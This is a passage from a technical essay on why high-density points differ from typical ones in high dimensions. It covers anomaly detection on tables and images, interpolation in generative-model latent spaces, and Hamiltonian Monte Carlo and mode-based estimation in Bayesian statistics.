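Kim and colleagues give two reasons why the tables behave differently from images. The first is that the tables have fewer dimensions, mostly under 100 columns, while a small colour image has 3,072 values. If the foreign source has lower entropy in each coordinate, every added coordinate can widen the gap in average log-likelihood and turn a slight tendency towards reversal into a strong one. To test this, they reduced images to smaller sets of roughly independent components and trained a flow on those.

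| Normal data | Foreign data | 1,024 components | 256 components | 30 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.084 | 0.204 | 0.349 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.121 | 0.275 | 0.471 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.993 | 0.914 | 0.862 |

With fewer components, the AUROC of plain likelihood moved towards 0.5, which weakened the reversal where there was one but also weakened detection where likelihood worked. Dimension alone therefore cannot explain why likelihood did so well on tables. Even with 30 components, house numbers tended to score higher than the normal images.

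Kim and colleagues' second reason is that pixels are more strongly related to one another than table columns are. They measure this indirectly by dividing a dataset's estimated intrinsic dimension by its number of columns or pixels. The ratio is below 0.02 for the four image collections they list, and between 0.39 and 0.81 for four of the tables. Of the 28 tables on which the flow did not rank first or second, 82 per cent had a ratio below 0.5. Kim and colleagues do not give the share for the other 19 tables, so this is only weak evidence that correlation caused the flow's lower rank.

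Their estimates for CIFAR-10, taken from earlier work, are 11 or 26 dimensions depending on the method, whereas Guth and colleagues found photographs with thousands. The two sets of estimates probably measure dimension at different scales. The lower ones come from distances between whole photographs, which are usually far apart, while the higher ones come from adding slight noise to a single photograph. The lower estimates may also be too low, since Kim and colleagues note that their methods underestimate when the true dimension is large.

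A third explanation is that anomalies in tables differ in kind from those in images. Pictures of house numbers are simpler and more uniform than a collection of photographs. Fraudulent payments or faulty machines, however, may vary more than normal ones, and a density threshold works best in that case. Kim and colleagues accept that the type of anomaly may have contributed, and say their findings may not extend to tables with many strongly related columns, such as genetic data.

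### The parts of the Gaussian picture that survive

Density and probability can differ even when the data are not Gaussian. Photographs show this more dramatically than a Gaussian does, since their densities differ by a factor of up to 10^14,000, yet an ordinary collection contains both plain and textured pictures. Supporters of typical sets are therefore right, at least about images, that a high density does not make an input common. In a table with ten columns, the difference between density and probability can be too small to matter.

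Photographs do not lie in a thin shell, so detectors are less sensitive on them. Suppose that a foreign source shifts the log-density by 0.1 nats per dimension in 4,096 dimensions, or 410 nats in total. If the normal data were Gaussian, this shift would be 9 standard deviations, and any threshold on the correct side would catch it. Given the spread measured among photographs, the same shift is about a tenth of a standard deviation, and a detector that uses only the log-density would do barely better than guessing. A two-sided test can detect house numbers because they shift the log-density by much more than this.

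A two-sided test with 5 per cent false alarms, split equally between the two ends, would accept photographs from about 5.4 to 21.2 decibels per dimension. The highest density in that band is about 10^6,470 times the lowest. The photographs rejected at the upper end would mostly be ordinary pictures of small objects on plain backgrounds, like the CIFAR-10 photographs that the test wrongly flagged in earlier experiments. The high-density rule would accept those pictures and is still guaranteed to give the smallest region, but it would also accept anything plainer.

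Data can still behave like a high-dimensional Gaussian within a group of similar inputs. In the mixture of two widths, each Gaussian meets the concentration condition by itself, and a test that first matched an input to one of them could reject inputs in the empty space between them. For photographs, someone would have to choose how to group them, perhaps by the amount of texture or the local dimension, because the entropy of the whole collection doesn't determine the groups.

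## Moving between points in a Gaussian latent space

Many people who train generative models first encountered the Gaussian shell while trying to make one image change smoothly into another. Their models contain a decoder, a network that turns a random vector into an image. The latent space is the space of these vectors, which usually come from a standard Gaussian during training. After training, researchers often choose two random vectors and decode a series of points between them. *Sampling Generative Networks* (White, 2016) notes that they often do this to show that a model has not simply memorized its training examples, since a model that had might jump abruptly from one example to the next.

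The obvious path between two latent vectors z₁ and z₂ is the straight line (1−t)·z₁ + t·z₂, for t from 0 to 1. In high dimensions, this line passes inside the shell. If the vectors are independent, each coordinate on the line has variance (1−t)² + t², which is 1 at the ends and ½ in the middle. With 512 dimensions, both ends have a norm (distance from the origin) of about 22.6, and the midpoint has a norm of about 16.0. The norms of random vectors have a standard deviation of 0.7, so the midpoint is about nine standard deviations inside the shell. A tenth of the way along, the path is three standard deviations inside. The chance that a random training vector has a norm of 16 or less is below 1 in 10^22, so the decoder has not been trained on vectors near the midpoint.

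A Gaussian latent space allows a cleaner comparison of the two definitions than photographs do, because the model's designer chose the latent distribution, so its density is known. The density at the midpoint is about e^128, or 4 × 10^55, times the density at either end. The high-density rule therefore rates the midpoint as more normal than the endpoints, while a typicality test rejects it. One can then decode the midpoint and look at the picture.

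### Spherical interpolation

White found that the pictures in the middle of straight paths were often poor. His example has 100 dimensions, where the norm falls from 10 to about 7, more than four standard deviations. His remedy was spherical linear interpolation, or slerp, a formula that Ken Shoemake had published in 1985 for animating rotations:

slerp(z₁, z₂; t) = [sin((1−t)θ) / sin θ] · z₁ + [sin(tθ) / sin θ] · z₂,

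where θ is the angle between the two vectors. If they have the same norm, the path is an arc of a circle around the origin and every point on it has that norm too. White tried slerp on variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks. (The latter train a decoder to fool a second network, which tries to tell generated images from real ones.) In his examples with identical endpoints, the weak images in the middle of the straight path did not appear on the arc.

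Huszár (2017), in *Gaussian Distributions are Soap Bubbles*, gave the shell its popular name. In high dimensions, a Gaussian is more like a soap bubble than the ball of mould, densest in the middle, that people tend to picture. To check any argument that involves Gaussian noise, he suggested rescaling all the noise vectors to the same norm and seeing whether the conclusion changes. He also warned against straight-line interpolation and proposed √p·z₁ + √(1−p)·z₂ instead. After readers objected, he added that this works only if the vectors are at right angles, and recommended slerp as more robust.

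Independent Gaussian vectors are nearly at right angles in high dimensions. In 512 dimensions, the angle between them typically differs from 90 degrees by only 2 or 3 degrees. But when the two vectors are identical, Huszár's first formula gives a midpoint 1.41 times as long as either, well outside the bubble.

Slerp does not quite reproduce the Gaussian either. The squared norm at its midpoint is close to the average of the squared norms at the endpoints, and averaging reduces the spread. The midpoints therefore lie in a shell with the right radius but only about 0.7 times the right thickness. This difference seems unlikely to harm a decoder's output.

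### Rescaling the straight line

A simpler correction is to divide the sum of the endpoints by √2 instead of 2. If z₁ and z₂ are independent standard Gaussian vectors, their sum is Gaussian with variance 2 in each coordinate, so (z₁ + z₂)/√2 is exactly a standard Gaussian vector. The ordinary midpoint, (z₁ + z₂)/2, has a variance of only 1/2 in each coordinate.

*Optimal transport maps for distribution preserving operations on latent spaces* (Agustsson, Timofte and colleagues, 2017) applies the same correction to other operations, dividing any weighted sum of independent latents by the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Without it, the norm can be too small or too large. The plain average of four latents has half the typical norm. An analogy such as z₃ + z₂ − z₁, which might add the difference between two faces to a third, has √3 times the typical norm if the three vectors are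 independent. With 512 dimensions that is about 39, or 23 standard deviations outside the shell.

The guarantee concerns random pairs of endpoints and can fail for a particular pair. Leśniak, Sieradzki and Podolak (2019), in *Distribution-Interpolation Trade off in Generative Models*, point out that if both endpoints are the same vector, the rescaled path moves away from it and comes back. A path between two identical pictures should presumably stay at that point, as the straight line does.

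Agustsson and colleagues also cover latent distributions that are not Gaussian, provided the coordinates are independent and share one distribution. Their method makes the smallest change, on average, that restores the original distribution:

1. Work out the distribution of a single coordinate after the operation.
2. Find the share of that distribution that lies below the coordinate's actual value.
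3. Replace the value with the one that has the same share below it in the original distribution.

If each latent coordinate is uniform between −1 and 1, averages of two such numbers cluster around zero, so the method moves them outwards. A midpoint coordinate of 0.5 is greater than 87.5 per cent of these averages, so the method moves it to 0.75, which is greater than 87.5 per cent of the uniform distribution.

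Under a uniform distribution on a cube, every point has the same density, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can reject a midpoint, just as neither can reject 100 heads from a fair coin. Yet in 100 dimensions, the midpoint between two random vectors has a norm of about 4.1, while the vectors themselves have norms near 5.8, a gap of more than six standard deviations.

Agustsson and colleagues used decoders trained on four image collections to test whether this matters. They measured the results with the Inception score, which is higher when a classifier assigns each image a label with high probability and the labels vary across images.

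| Training images | Latent distribution | Random latents | Average of two | Average of four | Average of four, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian | 7.90 | 7.12 | 5.84 | 7.91 |
| CelebA faces | Gaussian | 2.05 | 1.71 | 1.46 | 2.04 |
| Bedrooms | Uniform | 3.90 | 3.57 | 2.95 | 3.91 |
| Icons | Uniform | 3.70 | 3.56 | 3.45 | 3.69 |

Plain averages scored lower on every collection, by up to 29 per cent. Corrected averages and slerp results were both statistically indistinguishable from random latents. The lower scores on bedrooms and icons cannot come from an unusual density, because the latents there were uniformly distributed. A better explanation is that the decoders had not trained on vectors like the plain averages.

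### The cost of keeping paths straight

Leśniak and colleagues prove that straight-line interpolation changes every useful latent distribution with a finite mean, so replacing the Gaussian with another such distribution would not make the straight line preserve it.

Suppose that a distribution has a finite mean and that the midpoint of two independent samples has the same distribution as a single sample. The average of four samples is the midpoint of two such midpoints, so it also has this distribution, and by repetition so does the average of 2^n samples for every n. By the law of large numbers, this average approaches the mean as n grows. The distribution must therefore put all its probability on one point, so a decoder would always receive the same vector and make the same picture.

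The proof does not apply to distributions without a finite mean. One example is the Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve with much heavier tails. The average of any number of independent values drawn from it has the same distribution as a single value. Leśniak and colleagues trained a decoder on Cauchy latents. Moving along straight lines between latents then preserved the distribution, but latents with relatively large norms sometimes produced failed images.

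They had more success using the Cauchy distribution only to draw the path. They convert each Gaussian coordinate of the endpoints to the Cauchy value at the same quantile, draw a straight line between the converted points, and convert the line back. If the endpoints are drawn independently from the Gaussian, each point on the resulting curve follows exactly the same Gaussian. Unlike the rescaled line, the curve stays at a single point when the endpoints are equal.

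Kilcher, Lucchi and Hofmann (2017), in *Semantic Interpolation in Implicit Models*, accept some mismatch and put much more of the latent distribution's probability near the origin. Their latents have random directions and mostly small norms, much like the Gaussian mirage, so straight paths cross a region where the decoder has been trained on many points. Another option is to put all the latents on a sphere, where slerp preserves a uniform distribution exactly. *Beyond Gaussian Bottlenecks* (2026) uses a spherical latent space and shows reasonably smooth slerp transitions between the depth maps of two quite different scenes.

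### Decoders that cope with the middle

Points inside the shell sometimes decode well. When Agustsson and colleagues compared paths between CelebA faces by eye, the straight and corrected versions were almost indistinguishable, and they concluded that a model can generalize well enough for the mismatch not to matter. The faces still had the largest fall in Inception score. The score also rewards variety, so the midpoint faces may have been more alike rather than worse.

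Leśniak and colleagues found something similar near the origin, where Kilcher and colleagues had reported flawed faces. When Leśniak and colleagues repeated the experiment, sensible faces emerged there as training went on, so the earlier flaws may have come from stopping training too soon. The origin decoded to a kind of median face. Leśniak and colleagues still thought straight paths uninformative, because paths that all pass through the same face show little about how the model gets from one particular person to another.

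The truncation trick, a popular technique, deliberately uses latents from inside the shell. BigGAN, a generative adversarial network that Brock, Donahue and Simonyan published in 2018, applies it by redrawing any latent coordinate whose absolute value exceeds a threshold until it falls below. With a threshold of 1, the coordinates have a standard deviation of 0.54, so a 512-dimensional vector would have a norm of about 12, closer to the origin than the midpoint of a straight line between two typical latents. The images are cleaner and less varied than those from untruncated latents. With a threshold of 0.04, the latents are almost at the mode, and BigGAN's images of any one class look nearly the same.

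In 2018, Kingma and Dhariwal generated Glow's face images with reduced-temperature sampling, which multiplies the Gaussian noise by a number below 1. They often used 0.7. The straight-line midpoint of two independent latents is a Gaussian vector with standard deviation 1/√2, or about 0.71, so it has practically the same distribution as a latent sampled at temperature 0.7. Many of Glow's published faces therefore came from the region that White advised people to avoid.

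These techniques support the earlier defence of the mode, because latents that a typicality test would confidently reject can decode to images that people find better than usual. The fault is that the collection of images has too little variety, which a test on single images cannot detect. Truncation also doesn't work with every decoder. Brock and colleagues reported that it worked with only 16 per cent of their models, rising to 60 per cent when they added a training penalty meant to make the decoder smoother.

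The structure of a simple decoder suggests why moving inwards is often harmless. Each unit in its first layer computes a weighted sum of the latent coordinates. Over random latents, this sum follows a bell curve around the unit's baseline, so small deviations are the most common. At the straight-line midpoint between two random latents, the bell curve is 0.71 times as wide, so each unit's sum stays in a range that was common in training. It is unusual, though, for thousands of units to have small deviations at once. If later layers respond roughly in proportion, the decoder adds a fainter mixture of the usual features to its output for a zero input, such as the median face.

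Moving outwards is riskier. For the analogy z₃ + z₂ − z₁, the bell curve is 1.73 times as wide, so about 8 per cent of the values lie more than three of the original standard deviations from the mean, compared with 0.3 per cent in training. The failures on large Cauchy latents fit this account, and so do the random walks that Agustsson and colleagues took in latent space, adding a small random vector at each step without correcting the norm. The bedrooms and icons eventually became unrecognizable, and even the faces got visibly worse.

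### Diffusion and flow-matching models

Diffusion models and the closely related flow-matching models decode in many steps, and following a straight path between latents can ruin their images. In *Linear combinations of latents in generative models*, Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024) tested several kinds of path with the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1. They took 1,250 pairs of ImageNet photographs, each pair from a single class, and ran the generator backwards to find a latent for every photograph. They then decoded points between the two latents and checked whether a classifier still recognized the class. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) in the table compares the features of generated and real images, and lower is better.

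| Path | Images in the right class | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3.9% | 199 |
| Slerp | 64.6% | 42.6 |
| Norm-aware optimization | 62.1% | 46.0 |
| Rescaled line | 67.4% | 38.9 |

Norm-aware optimization searches for a path along which the points have likely norms. It took 30 seconds per path, compared with a few milliseconds for the other methods. Its inventors found it better than slerp, but Bodin and colleagues could not reproduce that result, even with the original code.

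The straight line does far worse than the other three methods, which differ little from one another. Plain averages of 3 to 25 latents did even worse. Only 0.3 per cent of them decoded to the right class, compared with 46 per cent after rescaling.

The rescaled line in the table is Bodin and colleagues' own method, though for a standard Gaussian the formula is the one Agustsson and colleagues gave in 2017. The newer version also handles a Gaussian with a non-zero mean. If the weights add up to α and their squares to β, and μ is the mean, the new latent is

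z = (1 − α/√β) · μ + (w₁z₁ + … + w_K z_K) / √β.

Bodin and colleagues also extend the method to other latent distributions and use it to build grids of images from a few examples. For instance, five pictures of sports cars define a five-dimensional space of cars. Without the correction, the grids contained either implausible images or the same image everywhere, depending on the model.

A latent for Stable Diffusion 2.1 has 36,864 values, so its norm is normally about 192. The midpoint of a straight line between two such latents has a norm of about 136, which is 79 standard deviations below the usual norm. Sampling from Glow at a temperature of 0.71 reduces the norm by the same factor, so the large number of dimensions cannot be the whole explanation for the failure.

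The many decoding steps probably matter too. At each step, the network takes a noisy image and a stated noise level, and estimates what to remove. It was trained only on images whose noise matched the stated level. A straight-line midpoint has half the noise variance stated at the first step, so the network may remove the wrong amount. The next step then starts from an image with a different error, and the errors can grow. *A Geometric Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2023) distinguishes straight lines, which shift the latent distribution, from slerp, which preserves it in the limit of many dimensions.

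A latent vector with a likely norm can still fail to produce a realistic image. Bodin and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the flow-matching model Stable Diffusion 3 a vector whose values were all equal, scaled to the most likely norm, and neither model produced a proper image. Random Gaussian vectors scaled to exactly the same norm produced realistic images. The constant vector is like the earlier point with every coordinate equal to 1, which has a typical norm but an extremely unusual average. The mode, which has the highest density, also failed to produce a proper image.

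These decoders therefore need something closer to strong typicality, which concerns the whole distribution of values. Bodin and colleagues check for it with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the share of values below any given level and the share expected from a bell curve. Among the latents of 200 photographs, some reproduced their photograph accurately but failed the test badly, and slerp paths between such latents often gave poor images. Using only latents that passed the test avoided many of these images. Bodin and colleagues acknowledge that the test may be stricter than a given network requires.

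### From a dense latent to a dense image

None of this shows which images have high density, because a decoder can change volume unevenly and so reorder the densities.

Suppose a decoder that preserves order turns a single standard Gaussian number z into a sample from the mixture of two bell curves centred at 0 and 4. It must map the median of one distribution to the median of the other, so z = 0, the densest latent, becomes x = 2, the point of lowest density between the peaks. The left-hand peak comes from z = −0.67.

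| Latent z | Latent density | Decoded value x | Density of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.67 | 0.318 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 0 | 0.399 | 2 | 0.054 |

The decoder stretches the line by a factor of 7.4 at z = 0 and 1.6 at z = −0.67, so z = 0 has the higher density in latent space but the lower density after decoding. A straight path from one peak to the other would cross the gap between them, even though a one-dimensional Gaussian has no shell around a nearly empty center.

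In a normalizing flow that changes volume by the same factor everywhere, higher-density latents decode to higher-density images, and lowering the temperature raises the density of the output. In other flows, the volume term can reverse this order. Images from a typical generative adversarial network have no ordinary density, because the decoder has fewer inputs than outputs. For example, a decoder that turns 512 numbers into the 12,288 values of a 64×64 colour image can reach only a surface of at most 512 dimensions within the space of possible images.

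## Why Bayesian computation does not aim at the mode

Bayesian statisticians deal with the gap between density and probability in a different setting. Their distributions describe the unknown parameters of a model, such as the effect of a drug, instead of images. They combine a prior distribution for the parameters with data to get a posterior distribution, p(θ | data), which gives the plausibility of each value of θ in light of the data. Almost every number they report is an average over this posterior:

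average of f = ∫ f(θ) · p(θ | data) dθ.

If f(θ) is the effect of the drug, the average is the posterior mean of that effect. If f(θ) is 1 when the drug helps and 0 when it doesn't, the average is the probability that it helps.

Betancourt (2017), in *A Conceptual Introduction to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, starts from this integral. Each small piece of parameter space contributes f times density times volume. The region near the mode has the highest density but very little volume. To illustrate this, Betancourt imagines a box around the mode with neighbouring boxes of the same size, which number 2 in one dimension, 26 in three and 3^D − 1 in D dimensions, or 59,048 for D = 10. Far from the mode there is plenty of volume but hardly any density. The contributions that matter come from the region in between, which Betancourt calls the typical set, and he considers evaluating the integrand anywhere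 else a waste of computation.

In Carpenter's Stan case study, the middle 99 per cent of draws from a 64-dimensional Gaussian were between about 6 and 10 units from the mode. The average squared distance from the mode is 64, but estimating it with the mode in place of the draws would give 0.

Betancourt's claim assumes that f doesn't vary enough to outweigh the density, and it can fail when f does. In 100 dimensions, let f(θ) = exp(−r²/2), where r is the distance from the centre of a standard Gaussian. Then f times the density is proportional to exp(−r²), and the main contributions to the average of f come from r ≈ 7.1. Draws from the Gaussian have r ≈ 10 and hardly ever reach that region. Statisticians compute similar averages when they compare models by averaging each model's likelihood over its prior.

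### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Statisticians usually estimate these integrals with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which generates a sequence of points, each from the one before, and averages f over them. The oldest version, random-walk Metropolis, proposes a random jump from θ to θ′ and accepts it with probability

min(1, p(θ′ | data) / p(θ | data)).

If it rejects the jump, it counts the old point again.

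In high dimensions, almost every random jump from the shell leads outwards, to lower density. Adding random noise with standard deviation s to each coordinate of a draw from a d-dimensional standard Gaussian lowers the log density by s²d/2 on average. With d = 10,000 and s = 0.1, the average drop is 50 nats, so the chain almost never moves. With s = 0.024, it accepts about a quarter of the jumps, but each is only about 2.4 long, while independent draws are about 141 apart. Because the jumps go in random directions, the chain needs well over 10,000 proposals to produce a nearly independent draw.

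Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses the gradient of the log density to make longer moves:

1. Give the current point a random momentum v, drawn from a standard Gaussian with d coordinates.
2. Treat the negative log density as the height of a landscape, and let the point roll over it without friction for a while. Its position changes at the rate v, and its momentum changes at the rate ∇ log p(θ | data).
3. Accept or reject the new position, to correct for errors in the simulated motion.
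4. Discard the momentum and start again.

The gradient always points toward higher density, so following it alone would lead to the mode. Betancourt compares the mode to a planet and the moving point to a satellite, which would crash into the planet if it started at rest but can stay in orbit with the right momentum.

For a standard Gaussian, the exact path is

θ(t) = θ₀ · cos t + v · sin t.

θ₀ and v both have lengths near √d and are nearly at right angles, so the path stays close to the shell. Slerp follows the same curve between two latent vectors at right angles. At t = π/2, the path reaches v, a new draw independent of θ₀. A computer can cover that distance in a few steps.

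### Starting a sampler at the mode

The mode can be a bad place to start sampling. In *HMC fails when you initialize at the mode*, Carpenter (2024) ran Stan's version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a 10,000-dimensional Gaussian and collected 4,000 draws under each of five settings. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would give an equally accurate average.

| Starting point | Step size | Effective sample size |
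|---|---|---|
| Mode | Fixed at 1 | 0 |
| Mode | Fixed at 0.5 | About 20 |
| Random | Fixed at 0.5 | About 2,000 |
| Mode | Adapted by Stan | About 9,000 |
| Random | Adapted by Stan | About 9,000 |

(The effective size can exceed 4,000 because successive draws can fall on opposite sides of the average, so that their errors partly cancel.)

Carpenter explains that every proposal from the mode has lower density, and that density falls quickly in high dimensions. This fully explains why a random-walk sampler tends to reject these proposals, but Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can move to lower density by converting kinetic energy into potential energy. If it simulated the motion exactly, a point starting at the mode would reach the shell in a quarter of a period, and the sampler would accept the move.

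The problem comes from moving in finite steps, which for this Gaussian causes an error in the total energy of ε²/8 times the change in r², where ε is the step size. Going from the mode to the shell changes r² by 10,000, so the error is about 310 nats at ε = 0.5 and 1,250 nats at ε = 1, and the sampler rejects the move. For a chain already on the shell, r² changes much less, so the same step size works well.

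By default, Stan avoids the problem by taking small steps at first and larger ones later. In the discussion below the post, Carpenter says he and his colleagues developed another algorithm, Pathfinder, with this in mind. Pathfinder runs an optimizer towards the mode and looks for the part of the route where the log density is close to its expected value.

### How the mode moves with the scale

Even when a computer can find the mode easily, its position depends on how someone chose to write the parameters. Suppose the posterior for u = log θ is a standard Gaussian. On the log scale, density peaks at u = 0, where θ = 1. On the original scale, the density is the log-scale density divided by θ, so its logarithm is

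−u²/2 − u + constant.

This peaks at u = −1, where θ = 0.37. The posterior mean of θ is 1.65 when calculated on either scale, and the probability that θ lies between any two values also stays the same.

With 100 independent parameters of this kind, the mode on the original scale has u = −1 in every coordinate. It is at distance 10 from the log-scale mode, about as far as typical samples are on the log scale.

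Re-expressing a parameter can also create a mode where there was none. In an example from Stan's *Posteriors with unbounded densities*, nine trials all succeed, and the posterior density for the success probability φ is proportional to φ^8.5 · (1−φ)^−0.5. This density has no mode because it grows without limit as φ approaches 1, but the posterior mean is 0.95. On the log-odds scale, log(φ/(1−φ)), the density is multiplied by φ(1−φ) and becomes proportional to φ^9.5 · (1−φ)^0.5, which peaks at φ = 0.95.

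Betancourt argues that typical sets do not have this weakness, because the changes in density and volume cancel. Gelman (2020) disagrees in *The typical set and its relevance to Bayesian computation*. A change of scale preserves the probability of any given region but alters which points are typical, as it did for the factory's pipes.

Gelman's example is a ten-dimensional Gaussian with every coordinate exponentiated, but the effect is easier to see in 100 dimensions. Let u be a coordinate before exponentiation. Typicality on the log scale depends on the sum of the u², which averages 100. Typicality on the original scale depends on the sum of the (u+1)², which averages 200 with a standard deviation of about 24. If u = 1 in every coordinate, the sums are 100 and 400, so the point is typical on the log scale but about eight standard deviations above the mean on the original scale. Almost all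 samples belong to both typical sets, however, so either set would do for computing averages.

### Eight schools

The mode can also mislead when a model has groups. In a standard example, eight schools each ran a randomized experiment on coaching for a verbal aptitude test. The table gives the estimated effects, in points, and their standard errors.

| School | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
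| Effect | 28 | 8 | −3 | 7 | −1 | 1 | 18 | 12 |
| Standard error | 15 | 10 | 16 | 11 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 18 |

In a hierarchical model, school j has a true effect θ_j drawn from N(μ, τ²), a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The observed effect y_j comes from N(θ_j, s_j²), where s_j is the standard error. The posterior density of all ten unknowns is proportional to

p(μ, τ) · ∏ N(θ_j; μ, τ²) · ∏ N(y_j; θ_j, s_j²).

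When every θ_j equals μ, the middle product is proportional to 1/τ^8 and the last product does not depend on τ. With a flat prior, dividing τ by 10 therefore multiplies the density by 10^8, so the density grows without bound as τ approaches 0. Stan's *Hierarchical priors* describes the same behaviour in regression models. An optimizer that maximizes this density ends up with no variation between schools and an effect of about 7.7 points for all of them.

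The density has this spike at "no variation" even when the schools plainly differ. A mode there might seem reasonable for the actual data, since the eight estimates differ by no more than their standard errors would lead one to expect. If the estimates were ten times larger, from −30 to 280, with the same standard errors, the density would have an ordinary peak at a large τ, but it would still be higher at "no variation" once τ fell below about 10^−11. On Stan's forum, in the thread *Hierarchical models not having a posterior mode*, Betancourt suggests that plenty of data and enough groups can exclude this singular mode. With Gaussian errors, however, the spike remains for any finite data, though an optimizer may well stop at the ordinary peak before reaching the spike.

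The spike has little probability because it has little volume. For a given small τ, the eight effects have to be within about τ of μ, which leaves a volume proportional to τ^8 and cancels the factor of 1/τ^8. Integrating over the effects gives the density of μ and τ alone:

p(μ, τ | data) ∝ p(μ, τ) · ∏ N(y_j; μ, s_j² + τ²).

This is finite at τ = 0. With flat priors on μ and τ, numerical integration gives a posterior for τ that still peaks at zero. However, its mean is about 6.6 points, and the probability that τ exceeds 10 is about 21 per cent. The average effect for school A is about 11 points instead of 7.7.

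Integrating out the effects therefore removes the infinite density, but the best single value of τ may still be zero. An online notebook by stephens999 (2018) applies empirical Bayes to the eight schools, estimating the distribution of effects from the data and then treating that estimate as exact. The method gives every school the same effect, 7.69.

*Avoiding Boundary Estimates in Linear Mixed Models Through Weakly Informative Priors* (Chung, Rabe-Hesketh and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with ten groups whose true effects have a standard deviation of 0.5, measured with errors of standard deviation 1. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variation between groups is zero in 37 per cent of such datasets, even though the groups differ.

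They keep the mode but change the prior. Their default penalty multiplies the likelihood by τ, which rules out an estimate of exactly zero. If the likelihood peaks at zero and falls away like half a bell curve with width w, the new peak is where log τ − τ²/(2w²) is largest, at τ = w, so the estimate is about one standard error from zero. The method needs no sampling, and its results approach maximum likelihood as the number of groups grows. A mode can thus be a serviceable estimate if one chooses carefully which parameters to integrate out and which prior to use.

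### Objections to aiming at typical points

The task is to sample from the whole posterior, and the typical set only describes where most of the draws fall. Carlos, a commenter on Gelman's post, complains that people come away thinking they should draw from some mysterious typical set instead of from the distribution. Gelman prefers to talk about the distribution of the log density. Carpenter also acknowledges in his case study that one could integrate equally well over the smallest set with the same probability as the typical set.

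The objection matters in practice when log densities don't concentrate. In the earlier mixture of two Gaussians with widths 1 and 4 in 1,000 dimensions, hardly any samples have a surprise near the entropy. A sampler that aimed for that value would miss both groups, but a correct sampler must visit both, whatever their log densities. In the same discussion, Radford Neal, who brought Hamiltonian Monte Carlo into statistics, warns that the method also struggles with a narrow, high peak and a broad, low one of equal probability. Moving from the narrow group to the wide one in this mixture would raise a point's surprise by nearly 1,400 nats, but a random momentum supplies only enough energy for a rise of about 500.

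With much data and few parameters, the choice between mode and mean hardly matters. If 9 of 10 trials succeed and the prior is flat, the posterior for the success probability has its mode at 0.90 and its mean at 0.83, a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations. With 900 successes in 1,000 trials, the gap is 0.0008 (less than a tenth of a standard deviation). Under fairly general conditions, posteriors with a fixed number of parameters approach a Gaussian as data accumulate, so a Gaussian centred on the mode, with its width set by the curvature there, gives good answers with little computation. Betancourt points out in the forum thread that a mode at the boundary, such as τ = 0, invalidates most of these guarantees. The number of parameters also doesn't stay fixed when data come from more schools, because each school adds one.

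The best single estimate depends on what counts as a mistake. The posterior mean minimizes the average squared error, while the mode is best if only an exactly correct answer counts. By this standard, the best guess for 100 tosses of the coin that lands heads 75 per cent of the time is "all heads", even though it is almost certain to be wrong. "All heads" is also best if each correct toss scores a point. It averages 75 points, while a guess generated by a similar coin averages 62.5. It is a poor answer only to a question about the whole sequence, such as the number of heads.

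For continuous parameters, every estimate has zero probability of being exactly right, so the corresponding reward is for landing within a tiny, fixed distance of the truth. That distance again depends on the scale.

### Neural-network weights

A Bayesian neural network has a posterior distribution over its weights, which can number in the millions. A common approximation, mean-field variational inference, gives each weight an independent Gaussian with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ, and trains these values using random samples of the weights.

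*Radial Bayesian Neural Networks* (Farquhar, Osborne and Gal, 2019) attributes this method's poor performance on large networks to the Gaussian shell. For a layer with D weights that all have the same standard deviation σ, samples lie about σ√D from the mean. They are also far from one another, so the training signal varies greatly between samples.

Their alternative keeps the random direction but replaces the length. If ε is a vector of D standard Gaussian numbers and r is one more, a sample of the weights is

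w = μ + σ · (ε / ‖ε‖) · r,

where σ multiplies each coordinate separately. If the standard deviations are equal, about two thirds of samples are within σ of the mean, regardless of D. This is the Gaussian mirage from earlier, shrunk by a factor of √D.

Farquhar and colleagues tested networks with about 15 million parameters on detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The table gives the AUROC for diagnosis on all images, and again after the 30 per cent with the most uncertain predictions are referred to experts.

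| Method | All images | After referring 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian weights | 0.636 | 0.626 |
| Gaussian weights with ad hoc adjustments | 0.939 | 0.964 |
| Radial weights | 0.943 | 0.968 |
| Ensemble of three ordinary networks | 0.939 | 0.972 |
| Ensemble of three radial networks | 0.945 | 0.981 |

Radial weights did far better than unadjusted Gaussian ones. But for a given σ, radial samples are also much closer to the mean, so some of the benefit may come from less noise rather than the different shape. The adjusted Gaussian method came close to the radial one, which suggests that the shell makes training harder but not impossible.

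The ordinary ensemble used only three sets of weights, each from a separate training run, with no samples around them. It had three times as many parameters as a single radial network. Training normally moves the weights towards high density, although it may stop before reaching an exact mode. Glow and most of the other generative models discussed so far use a single trained set of weights and produce good samples without averaging over a posterior.

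A single set of weights can do well because distance from the mode does not by itself change an average. If f is a linear function of the parameters, its average over a Gaussian posterior equals its value at the mode, however far from the mode the draws are. That distance matters when f curves enough that its changes on opposite sides of the mode do not cancel.

The posterior mean of a neural network's weights can be useless. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged, so a posterior that treats the units alike has many equivalent peaks. Averaging the weights over all these peaks would make every unit in a layer identical. Bayesian methods therefore average the networks' predictions rather than their weights.

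### From averages to individual inputs

The need to visit typical points when computing averages does not justify rejecting images near the mode. In 100 dimensions, excluding every point closer to a Gaussian's mode than half the usual distance changes the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 by at most about 10^−15. A computation can ignore this region because it is so improbable, but a detector that receives the grey picture must still classify it.

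Samplers don't reject a point because its density is too high. The Metropolis rule accepts every proposed jump to a higher density, including one straight to the mode. Such jumps are rare because few random proposals go in the right direction.

An unusually high log density can still be evidence that a chain has not converged. Carpenter measured how quickly Pathfinder reached the central 99 per cent of log densities, which is in effect a two-sided typicality test. This test makes sense because a point near the mode has an obvious alternative explanation, such as a bad starting value or an optimizer that went too far. Using it on an image would require a comparable reason to suspect another source, such as the stuck sensor or the covered lens.

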